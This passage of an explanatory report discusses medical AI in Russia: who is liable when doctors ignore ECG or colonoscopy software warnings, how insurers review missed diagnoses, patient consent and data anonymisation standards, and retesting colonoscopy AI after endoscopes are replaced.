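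Holding the doctor responsible is reasonable when the doctor can check the software's answer, but less fair when the software predicts a weak heart from an ECG that looks normal. If the doctor dismisses such a warning and the patient later falls ill, the record of the warning will look like evidence of negligence. The safe choice for the doctor is to order an ultrasound every time. Fear of liability could therefore fill the waiting list with healthy people even if the software is fairly accurate. Clear rules on when a doctor may ignore a warning would help, and the ministry could write separate rules for each use of the software.

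If nobody kept the video of a colonoscopy, it is impossible to tell whether a missed polyp never came into view or whether the software marked it and the doctor ignored it. ArtInCol's recordings could provide evidence that a doctor was careful, as well as evidence of carelessness.

In his April list, Putin also told the government to consider better legal protection for medical workers, Realnoe Vremya reported. According to nvsport.ru, he also asked for a system of professional liability insurance for doctors. These proposals concern medicine in general, but insurance could make AI errors easier to settle, because the patient could receive money while the clinic's insurer and the software maker argued over who should pay. Insurance would not determine what a doctor must do when the software gives a warning.

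A different kind of insurer, the company that handles a patient's OMS policy, already provides some protection. Under the 2026 Programme, it must review a check-up if, within a year of it, a doctor finds a disease that the check-up could have caught. In the example above, the insurer should look at the old ECG because the stroke happened within six months. The patient would normally still have to claim compensation separately.

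The one-year limit suits ECGs better than colonoscopies. An irregular heartbeat can cause harm within months, but an adenoma usually takes years to become a cancer, so most missed adenomas will never lead to a review. The reviews also do not cover healthy people who had unnecessary tests after a false alarm. Even so, if clinics recorded which software version they used at each check-up, insurers could compare missed diseases with and without AI across millions of people. This would cost little because insurers must do the reviews anyway.

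### Consent, patient data and foreign equipment

Patients in Russia must give informed consent before a medical procedure. It is unclear whether the consent form for a colonoscopy has to mention AI, or whether a patient may ask the doctor to switch it off. ECG patients may never learn that software read their recording. A sentence on the printed result would be an easy way to tell them.

Developers also want recordings for training and testing. Tatarstan's archive contains more than 12 million ECGs, and the republic intends to build a personal heart-rhythm profile for every resident. Doctors could use these profiles to compare a new ECG with a patient's earlier ones, and developers would find them valuable too. The profiles would need stronger protection than anonymous test files, because they are useful to a doctor only if they stay linked to the patient.

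Russia has had a national standard for anonymising medical test data since January 2025. Vadim Turlapov, a professor at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, listed it in a May 2026 presentation along with a provisional standard on the ethics of medical AI. The anonymisation standard covers DICOM files, the usual format for scans, but many ECG machines store recordings in other formats. A separate standard on test data for programs that analyse physiological signals, such as ECGs, took effect in January 2026, the same month as the wider AI allowance. ECG developers have therefore had less time to work with settled rules than makers of imaging software.

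Polyptron.AI can store its results on the clinic's own network or send them to a central server. With local storage, fewer people handle the data, but a central server makes it easier to compare hospitals and notice when a program starts making more mistakes.

Balanin said in November that Russia was moving to domestic medical equipment and software so that health care would not depend on foreign supplies. This could affect the accuracy of colonoscopy AI. Images from different endoscopes vary in colour and sharpness, and a program trained on one maker's images may do worse on another's. According to Pravda.ru, researchers at the university hospital in Würzburg, Germany, reduced false alarms by 40% by converting images to a common style. A hospital that replaces its Japanese endoscopes with Russian ones should retest the software before relying on it, even if the program has not changed.
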